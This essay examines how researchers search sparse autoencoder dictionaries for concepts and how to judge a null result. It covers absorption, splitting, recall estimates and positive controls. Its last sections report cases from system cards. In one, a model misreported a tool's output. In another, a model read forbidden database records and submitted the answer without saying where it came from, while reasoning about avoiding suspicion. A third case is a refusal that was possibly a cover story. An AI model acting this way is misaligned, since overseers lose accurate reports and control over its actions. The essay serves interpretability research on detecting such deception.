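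Training rewards this arrangement. Let $u$ be the direction for "starts with S" and $v$ the direction for "short", both of length 1 and at right angles. Every "short" starts with "S", so the activation on "short" is $u + v$. Now let the "short" latent take over a share $\delta$ of $u$, so that its direction becomes $v + \delta u$, and let the "S" latent's value on "short" drop to $1 - \delta$. The reconstruction is

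$$(1-\delta)\,u + (v + \delta u) = u + v,$$

which is perfect for any $\delta$. But the sum of the two values, which the sparsity penalty charges for, is $2 - \delta$. If "short" makes up a share $p$ of the tokens and other words starting with "S" a share $q$, the average charge is

$$p\,(2-\delta) + q.$$

The sparsity penalty is lowest at $\delta = 1$, where the "S" latent is inactive on "short". With $p = 0.05$ and $q = 0.20$, the penalty falls from 0.30 to 0.25 with no loss of accuracy.

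The proof lets the "short" latent's direction grow longer, which alone can lower a penalty on values. But *C²R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reaches the same conclusion with directions of fixed length, where the penalty on "short" falls from 2 to $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41. In an SAE that keeps a fixed number of latents active, absorption frees a place for another latent. The same pressure exists wherever one concept implies another. For example, every text about the World Series is about baseball, so a general baseball latent may be inactive on those texts.

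Absorption can also be partial. Chanin and colleagues trained small SAEs on artificial data with four known directions. When the four occurred independently, the SAE recovered them all. When a specific concept occurred only together with a general one, the specific concept's latent absorbed the general direction. If the strength of the general concept varied, the general latent could stay weakly active, at 0.22 instead of 1. If the specific concept appeared without the general one 5% of the time, the general latent's value was 0.67. A searcher who counts only strong activations would treat some of these cases as misses.

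Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every dictionary they tested, and more of it in wider and sparser ones. Their conservative measure counts a token only if the probe classifies it correctly, all the main latents for the letter are at zero, and a single other latent clearly has the largest effect on the answer. The measure also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because by then the model has copied the letter to a later token. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) explains that SAEBench, a later suite of tests for SAEs, avoids this limit by measuring how much each latent contributes to the probe's direction.

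Absorption causes errors in several kinds of search. The "S" latent's page of examples looks convincing, but a searcher who tests the latent on "short" may reject it because it doesn't fire. Attribution on the same word returns latent 1085, which the searcher will probably dismiss as a latent for the word "short".

Grouping latents helps less with absorption than with splitting. Suppose a general latent has perfect precision and a recall of 0.7, and 60 word latents have absorbed the remaining 30% in equal shares. Adding one word latent raises the F1 from 0.824 to 0.827, a gain of 0.003, which is well below the gain of 0.03 that counts as a split. The procedure therefore stops at the general latent, although full coverage would take all 61 latents.

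### Dictionaries trained to avoid these faults

Jin and colleagues blame both faults on sparsity rules that treat each activation separately, so nothing encourages an SAE to use the same latent for a concept every time. They add a loss term that penalises pairs of latents with similar directions according to their activations across a whole batch. They compared this method with others in dictionaries of 65,536 latents for Gemma 2 2B. Matryoshka SAEs, whose latents form nested sets that each have to reconstruct the activation, had the least splitting and absorption but reconstructed activations less well. Jin and colleagues' method had the least of both among the methods that kept reconstruction intact. *HiPACE* (2026) notes that SAEBench also found Matryoshka SAEs strongest, at moderate levels of sparsity.

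None of these methods fully removes the faults, and someone searching a released dictionary can't retrain it. Label scores don't reveal the faults either. In Jin and colleagues' tests, the average score was 0.92 both with and without their extra term, and 0.91 for the Matryoshka SAEs, even though the amount of absorption differed.

A more direct solution is to assign concepts to latents in advance. In *AlignSAE*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained a standard SAE on GPT-2's activations for questions about invented people, covering six relations such as birth city. For each relation, they measured how much more informative the best latent was than the second-best. The difference was zero for all six, which they attribute to training that gives no latent an incentive to capture a relation exclusively. A difference of zero could also mean that two latents track the relation equally well,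 or that none does.

Yang and colleagues then continued training with labelled examples, so that each relation got its own latent. In 94.8% of cases, swapping these latents' values made the model answer about a different relation. This training makes searching unnecessary for the chosen relations, but doesn't help with a concept nobody thought to include. The researchers acknowledge that the one-to-one assignment comes from their training and need not reflect how the model represents the relations.

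### Adding a latent's neighbours

Latents that share a concept often have similar directions, so finding one may lead to the others. Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, used this idea to choose groups of latents for steering. Their three tasks were to make the model write positively, be less toxic, and answer from a given passage when the passage contradicts what the model learned in training. They ranked latents with four scores, including mean difference and frequency difference, and steered with the top $k$ together.

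They first varied $k$ from 100 to 1,500 in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 2 7B. Success usually rose quickly and then levelled off or fell, and no method kept improving as the list grew. Mean difference appeared to be an exception on toxicity in Llama, but only because the model stopped producing meaningful text with long lists, which the toxicity measure counted as success.

They then fixed $k$ at 100 and tested whether the top 100 latents were the best choice. They kept the top 50 and drew the other 50 at random from those ranked 51st to 150th. Some of the 32 random sets steered better than the top 100. This is weaker evidence against the top 100 than it sounds, since about half of the sets would beat it if all the latents in that range were equally useful. It does show that a latent's exact rank in that range is a poor predictor of its value for steering.

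To explain this, Liu and colleagues trained a linear probe for each task and compared the probes' directions with those of the latents. Similarity fell steeply with rank, but several low-ranked latents were close to the probe's direction. They think these latents represent parts of split concepts and scored low because they were less active on the texts. The comparison supports this only indirectly, because a latent can have the right direction and still be inactive on most texts about the concept.

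A method called NIFS starts with a pool of the top $2k$ latents. It goes down the ranking and adds each latent together with its nearest neighbours in the pool, until the group has $k$ members. With $k = 100$ and three neighbours each, the group could consist of the top 25 latents and 75 neighbours. NIFS steers more weakly with neighbours that are less similar to the latents chosen by rank.

The table shows success rates in percent when the original ranking used mean difference.

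| Model and task | Top $k$ | With neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, sentiment | 59.67 | 62.69 |
| Llama 2 7B, toxicity | 80.80 | 85.30 |
| Llama 2 7B, conflicting passage | 68.49 | 68.57 |
| Gemma 2 2B, sentiment | 46.86 | 47.47 |
| Gemma 2 2B, toxicity | 73.77 | 73.79 |
| Gemma 2 2B, conflicting passage | 58.47 | 59.66 |

NIFS had the higher average in all 24 combinations of model, ranking score and task, but the median gain was only about 1.2 points. Seventeen of the gains were statistically significant at a lenient threshold of $p < 0.1$.

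In a further test on toxicity, replacing the neighbours with random latents from the pool lowered success by 2 to 6 points, which suggests that the neighbours themselves matter. These results are hard to combine with those in the table, though, because the baseline for mean difference on Gemma was 68.57% in this test and 73.77% in the table.

Similar directions can help someone searching a dictionary find related latents, but the matches need checking. One latent that NIFS used was labelled as expressing strong frustration or anger, and a neighbour with a similarity of 0.20 was labelled as profanity and strong negative emotions. A latent for differing values in relationships had a neighbour with a similarity of 0.44 that was labelled as coding errors. Either that label is wrong or the directions are similar for some reason other than meaning.

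NIFS also can't find a latent outside the enlarged shortlist, such as one ranked 201st when $k = 100$, however similar its direction. Liu and colleagues found that a larger pool didn't improve steering and sometimes made it worse, but a searcher can look for neighbours in the whole dictionary and test each one on labelled text. This should work better for split concepts than for absorbed ones. The absorbing latents that Chanin and colleagues found usually had a similarity of only 0.05 to 0.15 with the probe, so many unrelated latents may be just as close.

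### Matching a concept to a group

With labelled examples, a searcher can choose a group of latents by how well it covers the concept, as *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* does. The labels are attributes of birds, such as a spotted breast, and objects in photographs. The paper's dictionaries are for images and have 128 to 4,096 latents, so its figures don't carry over directly to language models.

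In one-to-one matching, each concept gets the latent with the highest F1. In many-to-one matching, an algorithm builds a group step by step:

1. It picks the latent that best matches the images labelled with the concept.
2. It sets aside the labelled images on which that latent is active.
3. It picks the latent that best matches the remaining labelled images, and repeats.
4. It stops when another latent would no longer raise the group's F1, or when the group has three members.

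The group counts as active if any member is. In the baseball example, the algorithm would pick three of the four latents and reach an F1 of 0.86. Groups did better than single latents for all four types of SAE and on both sets of images, but still much worse than linear probes trained on the image model's activations.

The paper motivates grouping latents with the attribute "striped belly", which a dictionary might split into one latent for stripes and one for bellies. Its algorithm would handle this case badly, because the group would also be active on a bird with striped wings and on one with a plain belly. The concept is present only when both latents are active, as with the two latents that together specify New York City. A k-sparse probe can represent groups that need both latents and groups that need only one, because its threshold can be set for either. That flexibility also makes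 it easier to fit a group to a concept that the dictionary doesn't contain.

### How large a group can be

If any group of latents can count as representing a concept, a dictionary contains almost every concept. Given 200 texts and 200 latents whose activations on them are linearly independent, some weighted sum of the latents will reproduce any labelling of the texts, even a random one. Small groups can also match a labelling by chance, because there are so many of them. A dictionary of 65,536 latents has about 47 trillion groups of three, while there are only 1.1 trillion ways to label 40 texts as having a concept or not.

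Suppose a searcher has 20 positive and 20 negative texts, and the dictionary has 10,000 irrelevant latents, each active on a random 5% of texts. About 57 of these latents will be active on at least four positive texts and no negative ones. Five of the 57 that overlap little would cover most of the positive texts with perfect precision, so the searcher would seem to have found a split concept. On new texts, the same five would be active on about 23% of both the positive and the negative texts, for an F1 of 0.31.

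The basic safeguard against chance matches is to choose the group of latents on one set of texts and score it on another. Chanin and colleagues kept 20% of their tokens for testing. The searcher can also repeat the whole selection with shuffled labels to see what score chance produces. The image study similarly subtracts an untrained SAE's matching score, which rises with the number of latents, from the trained SAE's.

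Testing latents on new texts from the same source doesn't rule out that they respond to something else the positive texts share, such as newspaper style. The image study tests for this with pairs of pictures that differ in one attribute, such as the same bird with a solid and a spotted breast, and checks whether the matched latents change as they should. For one type of SAE, matching scores on the birds mostly rose with dictionary size, while scores on this test peaked at a small size and then fell sharply. A similar test for text could use pairs of texts in which only the sport changes.

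The searcher should also set a maximum group size before looking at the results, and require each new latent to improve the F1. The image study allows up to three latents. Chanin and colleagues tried up to 15 and required each new one to raise the F1 by at least 0.03. If latents with perfect precision divide a concept into $n$ equal parts, the last one adds $1/(2n-1)$ to the F1, so without a size limit, a threshold of 0.03 would allow up to 17 parts.

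A strict limit on group size can cause a search to miss a concept that is divided among many latents. If ten precise latents divide baseball equally, the best group of three has an F1 of only 0.46, and a searcher who reports just that result would conclude that the dictionary doesn't contain baseball. Reporting the F1 on new texts for each group size is more informative. The F1 would climb steadily to 1 at ten latents for this concept, but would stay low for a group that fits only by chance, however many latents the searcher added.

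## Testing whether a concept is missing or was only missed

A searcher who has a few hundred texts marked for whether they contain a concept can score every latent in the dictionary against them. This test doesn't use the latents' labels or a shortlist, so a mislabeled latent is tested the same way as any other. If the best latent and the best small group of latents both score poorly, the searcher has direct evidence that the dictionary lacks the concept.

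### Scoring a dictionary against tagged posts

Jørgensen and Hansen scored whole dictionaries this way, using the tags on Stack Exchange posts. They took posts from 11 of the network's forums, including cooking, law, physics and sports, and added other users' comments. They ran the text through the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, with dictionaries of about 131,000 latents for layers 17 and 32. For most forums, the experiment takes less than a day on one high-end server, so it costs far less than relabelling a dictionary with an agent.

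A post counts as a hit for a latent if the latent is active on more than a fraction $\tau$ of the post's tokens. Jørgensen and Hansen tried 19 values of $\tau$ from 0.05 to 0.95 and kept the best one for each pair of latent and tag.

Ordinary F1 makes a latent look worse on a rare tag than on a common one. Suppose a latent hits 80% of the posts with a tag and 1% of the posts without it. With 100 tagged posts and 1,000 untagged ones, it has 80 correct hits and 10 false ones, for an F1 of 0.84. With 100 tagged posts and 10,000 untagged ones, it has 100 false hits, and its F1 falls to 0.57. The calibrated F1 corrects for this by weighting the false positives:

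$$F_1^c = \max_\tau \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + w\,FP + FN}, \qquad w = \frac{(1-\pi_0)\,\pi}{\pi_0\,(1-\pi)}.$$

Here $TP$ is the number of correct hits, $FP$ the number of false hits, $FN$ the number of tagged posts the latent misses, and $\pi$ the share of posts with the tag. The result is the F1 the latent would have if a fixed share $\pi_0$ of posts had the tag, so scores for different tags are comparable.

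The choice of $\pi_0$ also affects which latents rank highest. Jørgensen and Hansen set it to 0.001. For a tag on 1% of posts, $w$ is then about 10, so one false hit counts as much as ten missed posts. With 100 tagged posts among 10,000, a latent with 80 correct hits and 20 false ones has an ordinary F1 of 0.80 but a calibrated F1 of 0.42. A latent with 40 correct hits and no false ones scores 0.57 on both, so it ranks higher on calibrated F1 even though it misses most of the tagged posts.

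They chose this value because it gave the best steering results. They think it helps because users seldom tag side topics, and a heavy penalty on false positives raises the threshold until only posts mostly about the topic count. Ordinary F1 did badly at first but seemed to work well in a later run, perhaps because they had excluded more of the rare tags by then. Someone looking for a broad latent may well prefer F1.

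Activation frequency, like averaging over tokens, works badly for concepts that a text expresses in one place. Even at the lowest threshold, a latent must be active on more than 15 tokens of a 300-token post to count as a hit, so maximum activation works better for these concepts.

### From scores to steering

Jørgensen and Hansen then applied three filters. They dropped tags with fewer than 50 posts, because the scores of rare tags are erratic. They also dropped latents with an output score, a measure from Arad and colleagues, below 0.001. From the remaining latent-tag pairs, they kept the 50 with the highest calibrated F1.

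To check the pairs, they steered the model with each latent on 20 AxBench instructions and had a language model rate the answers. They tried 20 steering strengths per latent, chose one using some of the answers, and scored it on others. For several forums, the average rating was about the same as the one AxBench reported for LoRA, though prompting still did better. Steering came close to prompting on the rating for including the concept. Some ratings may even have been too low. A latent matched to the ornithology tag made the model describe Walt Disney as a mousey-looking bird who grew up alongside finches, yet this answer scored zero for including the concept.

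Tags like "baseball" are simpler than most automated labels, so they could have raised the scores by being easier to judge. Prompting also did better with tags than with Neuronpedia's labels, which fits this explanation. But Jørgensen and Hansen also compared their selected latents with random ones, using the original Neuronpedia labels for both, and the selected latents steered better even without the output-score filter. Part of the gain therefore comes from the choice of latents. The old labels of the selected latents also can't all be wrong, so a label search would probably have found some of these latents.

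Sparsity is another possible explanation. The selected latents come from dictionaries with about ten latents active per token, while the Neuronpedia baseline uses less sparse dictionaries for the same layers. When Jørgensen and Hansen tried their method on less sparse dictionaries, steering worked about as well, so this difference probably matters little. Their failure to steer Llama 3.1 8B well with latents chosen the same way is a more serious limit.

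The experiment kept only the best 50 pairs, so it shows that some topics have good latents but not what share of topics do. A tag outside the 50 may have a slightly worse latent or none at all. The output-score filter may also have removed latents that detect a topic well without promoting any words about it. To test for absence, a searcher would drop both filters and report the best score for every tag, measured on posts not used to choose the latent or the threshold. The searcher would also score small groups of latents, in case the dictionary has split a concept across several of them.

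The method can only find concepts that someone has tagged. Stack Exchange users tag posts by subject, so no tag marks the posts whose author is hiding a motive. For most concepts that interest safety researchers, someone has to write or collect the tagged texts first, and any surface difference between the tagged and untagged texts will again favour the wrong latents.

### Comparing latents with a probe

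A low score for every latent could also mean that the model doesn't represent the concept at that layer. A linear probe trained on the same activations helps to tell the two apart:

- If the probe fails on new texts too, the layer probably doesn't represent the concept in a form that a linear classifier can read, and a better search of the dictionary won't help.
- If the probe succeeds but no latent or small group does, the dictionary lacks the concept.
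- If a latent succeeds but an earlier search did not return it, the earlier search missed it.

The accuracy required of a latent should be lower than a probe's, because latents are usually worse detectors. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) measured the difference in *SynthSAEBench* using artificial activations, each the sum of a few dozen directions out of 16,384 known ones, which they call features. Some features were active only when a more general one was, and some tended to occur together. They trained SAEs on these activations and compared each latent with the feature whose direction it matched best. The best type of SAE reached an average F1 of about 0.88, while linear probes for the 4,096 most frequent features averaged 0.97. A searcher who required an F1 of 0.95 because a probe had reached it would therefore reject many latents that track a single feature fairly well.

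If the required accuracy is too low, on the other hand, almost any dictionary will pass. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on real activations but kept part of each one, such as the latents' directions or the encoder weights, at or near its random starting values. These partly random SAEs scored 0.87 for the interpretability of their latents, against 0.90 for normal ones, and 0.69 against 0.72 for how well their latents identified labelled concepts. If a search "finds" a concept just as easily in such a dictionary, the test texts are probably too easy to tell apart.

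Exhaustive scoring against human labels may be less prone to this problem than other measures. In tests on image models, *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* found that only its own two measures, the matching score and the test with altered images, reliably distinguished trained SAEs from untrained ones. But an untrained SAE is an easier baseline to beat than one with only some of its weights frozen.

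### How likely a concept is after a failed search

When a searcher has too little marked text to score the whole dictionary, a failed search by another procedure may be the only evidence available. How much it shows depends on the search recall $r$. Let $p$ be the probability, before the search, that the dictionary contains the concept, and $s$ the probability that the search reports a find when the concept is absent. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the dictionary contains the concept after a result of "not found" is

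$$P = \frac{p\,(1-r)}{p\,(1-r) + (1-p)(1-s)}.$$

Suppose the dictionary contains 50 of 100 concepts. A search with a recall of 0.6 and no false finds misses 20 of those 50. It also doesn't find the 50 absent concepts, so 20 of the 70 concepts not found are in the dictionary, and $P$ is 0.29. With a recall of 0.95, the search misses 2.5 concepts on average, and $P$ falls to 0.05.

The probability before the search that a concept has a latent matters as much as the recall. The table gives $P$ for concepts that are unlikely to have a latent, have an even chance of having one, or almost certainly have one, again assuming no false finds.

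| Search recall | $p = 0.1$ | $p = 0.5$ | $p = 0.95$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.33 | 0.90 |
| 0.6 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.88 |
| 0.84 | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.75 |
| 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.49 |

The concept of baseball belongs in the last column for any large dictionary. If a search with a recall of 0.6 fails to find it, there is still an 88% chance that the dictionary contains it, and even a recall of 0.95 would not settle whether it is there. For a very rare concept, a failed search changes the probability little, because the dictionary probably had no latent for it.

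False finds make a "not found" result slightly less informative, because the search then gives that result less often when the concept is absent. Suppose a concept is equally likely to be present or absent, and the search has a recall of 0.6. If the search also falsely finds one in five absent concepts, the probability $P$ that a concept is present despite a "not found" result rises from 0.29 to 0.33.

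### Second searches and chains of steps

A second search helps only if it finds concepts the first one missed. If two searches each have a recall of 0.6 and their misses are independent, both miss a concept in the dictionary with probability $0.4 \times 0.4 = 0.16$, so their combined recall is 0.84. With an even prior, $P$, the probability that the dictionary contains a concept that wasn't found, then falls from 0.29 after one search to 0.14 after both. If the second search misses all the same concepts as the first, $P$ stays at 0.29. If it finds a quarter of the concepts the first one missed, $P$ falls to 0.23.

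A keyword search and an embedding search of the same labels both tend to miss latents with bad labels. Searching labels and ranking latents by their activations on contrasting texts should have fewer misses in common. Both methods can still miss the same latent if the searcher uses labels to decide which top-ranked latents to keep, or if the latent is inactive on most texts about the concept.

Recall also falls quickly when a search has several steps. Suppose that 70% of the concepts in a dictionary have a latent with an adequate label, that the query puts 80% of those latents on the shortlist, and that the searcher accepts 90% of the ones on the shortlist. The search recall is then

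$$0.7 \times 0.8 \times 0.9 \approx 0.5,$$

and a failed search with an even prior leaves a one-in-three chance that the concept is there. The figures are invented, but 0.7 for the labels isn't pessimistic, given that Parkhamchuk and Payne faulted 38% of the labels they checked. Some faulty labels will still match a query, of course.

Improving the weakest step usually raises recall the most. Raising the share of adequate labels from 0.7 to 0.9 would increase recall to 0.65, while never rejecting a correct latent would increase it only to 0.56. Scoring every latent against marked text removes the first two steps. Recall then depends on how well the texts represent the concept and how much accuracy the searcher requires.

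### Estimating recall with positive controls

To estimate recall, a searcher needs positive controls, which are concepts known to be in the dictionary. The estimate is the share of these controls that the search finds. Someone else should choose the controls and mix them with the real targets, so that the searcher doesn't try harder on the controls.

A handful of controls isn't enough to show that a search has high recall. A search that finds all of 20 controls could still have a recall of only 0.86, since a search with that recall would find all 20 about 5% of the time ($0.86^{20} \approx 0.05$). Showing with 95% confidence that recall is at least 0.95 requires the search to find 59 controls out of 59.

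Exhaustive scoring produces pairs of latents and tags that would make good controls for a label search. If a latent tracks the "baseball" tag well on new posts, the dictionary contains baseball, and a second person can try to find it through the labels alone. The models that Cywiński and colleagues trained to keep secrets provide another kind of control, but a concept planted in the model may have no latent in the dictionary, so further tests are needed to tell whether a failed search missed the concept or the dictionary lacks it.

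Controls can also be too easy. Suppose a search finds 95% of common, concrete topics but only 40% of rare, abstract ones. A searcher who used controls such as baseball and cooking would estimate recall at 95%. If the searcher initially thought there was a 50% chance that the dictionary had a latent for strategic lying, a failed search would lower that estimate to 5%. With the true recall of 40%, the chance is 38%.

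Controls are likely to be easy unless someone deliberately chooses hard ones, because the concepts known to be in a dictionary tend to be common. Jørgensen and Hansen's pairs, for instance, are the 50 best among tags with at least 50 posts. Dictionaries are also more likely to contain common concepts. Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations from 3,200 features whose frequency ranged from about three in a million to 6%. They gave each SAE 3,200 latents and the right number of active latents, so it could in principle have learned every feature. Three of the four types of SAE recovered 7% to 9% of the features, and the fourth recovered 43%, nearly all of them among the most frequent. All four still explained 71% of the variance in the activations, so good reconstruction is not evidence that rare concepts have latents.

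### Dictionaries with known contents

With artificial activations, the searcher can know both what a dictionary contains and what it lacks. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend training SAEs with 4,096 latents on their 16,384 features, because real dictionaries probably also have fewer latents than the model has concepts. At least 12,288 features then have no latent of their own. To get the two properties of the search that Bayes' rule requires, a searcher could look for a sample of the features that have a latent, which would give the recall $r$, and a sample of those that don't, which would give the rate of false finds $s$.

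The average F1 of 0.88 can't replace this recall because it is an average over latents, so features without a latent don't lower it. A dictionary can have a high average F1 while lacking most of the features, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's result is compatible with the poor recovery that Korznikov and colleagues found.

A searcher can use artificial activations to test a scoring rule, a shortlist length or a method for building groups, but not steps that involve reading texts or searching labels, because the data has neither. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) has the same limitation. It uses Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's data to check whether common measures of SAE quality agree with the ground truth, and the three measures it can check this way all work without written labels.

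These features are also easier to find than many real concepts. The rarest are active in about one sample in 2,000, whereas Paulo and colleagues found that a typical latent in a real dictionary is active in less than one context in 10,000. Each feature is also a single direction, which may not be true of every concept in a language model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that they can't set the number of features or the strength of their correlations to realistic values, because nobody knows those values for a real model. Recall on such data is therefore best treated as an optimistic estimate.

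### Null results in two system cards

AI developers now use latents as evidence in system cards, the testing reports they publish with new models. In the card for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026), Anthropic describes an SAE for one layer about two thirds of the way through the model. An automated pipeline wrote pairs of contrasting texts for concepts chosen in advance, including deception, distress and awareness of being tested. Researchers used these pairs to choose latents, then monitored those latents on a fraction of the transcripts from the later stages of training.

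In one null result in the card, a user asked the model to help disguise test prompts so that another model couldn't tell it was being tested. The model refused, giving as one reason that this would undermine safety testing, although the purpose was to improve it. Anthropic wondered whether this odd reason was a cover story. The only worrying latents for concealment, deception or false excuses that researchers found active where the model gave the reason were already active on the user's request. They took these to reflect how the model interpreted the request.

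The request was about deceiving a model, so latents for deceptive behaviour were already active before the answer began. If one of them also responds to dishonest excuses, its activity here would not be evidence of one. The null result therefore covers only the latents that the request did not activate. A similar request with nothing deceptive in it would be a better test.

The same card contains two cases that could serve as positive controls, though Anthropic doesn't present them as such. In one, a tool returned 492 as the answer to a mathematics problem, but the model said the tool had returned 491, the correct answer. Latents for deception and mistakes were active just after the false report. Researchers had already noticed this kind of misreporting in the model's behaviour, so the active latents weren't the reason they selected the case.

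In the other, an early version of the model replied in Russian to a message written entirely in English. The user mentioned drinking vodka at 3 a.m. while their mother slept in the next room. A latent for Russia became active at the word "next", before the message mentioned vodka. This is a useful control because the text never names the concept. But Russia is a concrete and common concept, so finding its latent is little evidence of how often a search would find one for a hidden motive.

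For Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), Anthropic chose latents in much the same way and added others that researchers had noticed while studying individual transcripts. In one case, the model had instructions not to read certain database records, which contained the answer to its task. It wrote an overly broad search query, saw the answer, and submitted it without saying where it came from. No worrying latents were active when it wrote the query, which Anthropic takes as a sign that it made the query too broad by accident.

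The rest of the transcript partly supports this reading. Once the answer appeared, latents for cheating and for having privileged information became strongly active, and later so did latents for avoiding suspicion, so the dictionary does have latents that respond to this kind of misconduct. But by then the model was openly discussing the problem and reasoning that its result should look "tight but not implausibly tight". An unspoken plan to make the query too broad would be harder to detect and might involve other latents.

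Bayes' rule also applies to a single moment in a transcript. Here $r$ is the probability that a monitored latent would be active if the model had the intention. It is the probability that the researchers found a latent for the concept, multiplied by the probability that this latent responds when the concept is present. If these are 0.8 and 0.7, $r$ is 0.56. With an even prior, the chance that the model had the intention is then still 31% if no monitored latent is active. An accident was probably more likely than not to begin with, so the true figure may be lower.

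The two cards state which part of the model the SAE reads, how the researchers chose latents and what kinds of concept they looked for. Anthropic also says that it flagged a transcript of Mythos Preview when a latent's highest activation was in the 99th percentile of a calibration set. This is a sensible way to find transcripts worth reading, but the number of flags is a poor measure of how common a behaviour is. If the calibration set resembles the monitored transcripts, each latent flags about 1% of them. If a behaviour occurs in 5% of transcripts, a single latent would then leave at least four in five cases unflagged.

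Neither description of the method gives the size of the dictionary, the accuracy of the chosen latents on new text or an estimate of recall. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic did check that the SAE, which was trained on one version of the model, transferred to other versions, by confirming that reconstruction error and sparsity stayed stable. That doesn't show that each latent still tracks the same concept. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic found that the effects of steering individual latents often changed during training.

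A second method that misses different concepts would strengthen these null results. Anthropic also trained a version of the model to describe activations in words, without using an SAE. In the database case, the descriptions Anthropic quotes come from after the answer appeared. Descriptions from the moment of the query would be better evidence of whether the query was an accident. Anthropic did check this method for false alarms when looking for awareness of being tested. It found signs of such awareness in 7.6% of the model's turns in simulated audits, compared with about 0.3% in ordinary coding sessions inside the company. The equivalent control for a null result would use transcripts in which the model is known to have had a hidden intention.

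### What a report of "not found" should specify

Most of the missing information would fit in a paragraph. A reader needs to know:

- the model, layer, token positions and dictionary, including how many latents it has and how many are dead
- the definition of the concept, with examples, and whether it refers to the subject of a text or to something the model is doing
- the queries or texts, the score, the method of pooling and the length of the shortlist
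- the accuracy that a latent had to reach, the largest group allowed and the best result on new texts
- the performance of a probe on the same texts and layer
- the number of positive controls, how they compare with the target in frequency and abstractness, and how many the search found
- the number of false finds for concepts known to be absent, or in a dictionary with random parts

For example, a team might report that it ranked all 131,072 latents of a dictionary by their response to concealment and tested the top 200, alone and in groups of up to three. The best F1 on new texts was 0.45, below the required 0.8, while a probe reached 0.90. The same procedure found 54 of 60 control concepts that were about as rare and abstract as concealment, for an estimated recall of 0.9. Assuming a 50% prior chance that the dictionary contains the concept, and no false finds, the chance that it does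 after the failed search is 9%. With only 60 controls, a recall of 0.8 is just plausible, and would raise that chance to 17%.
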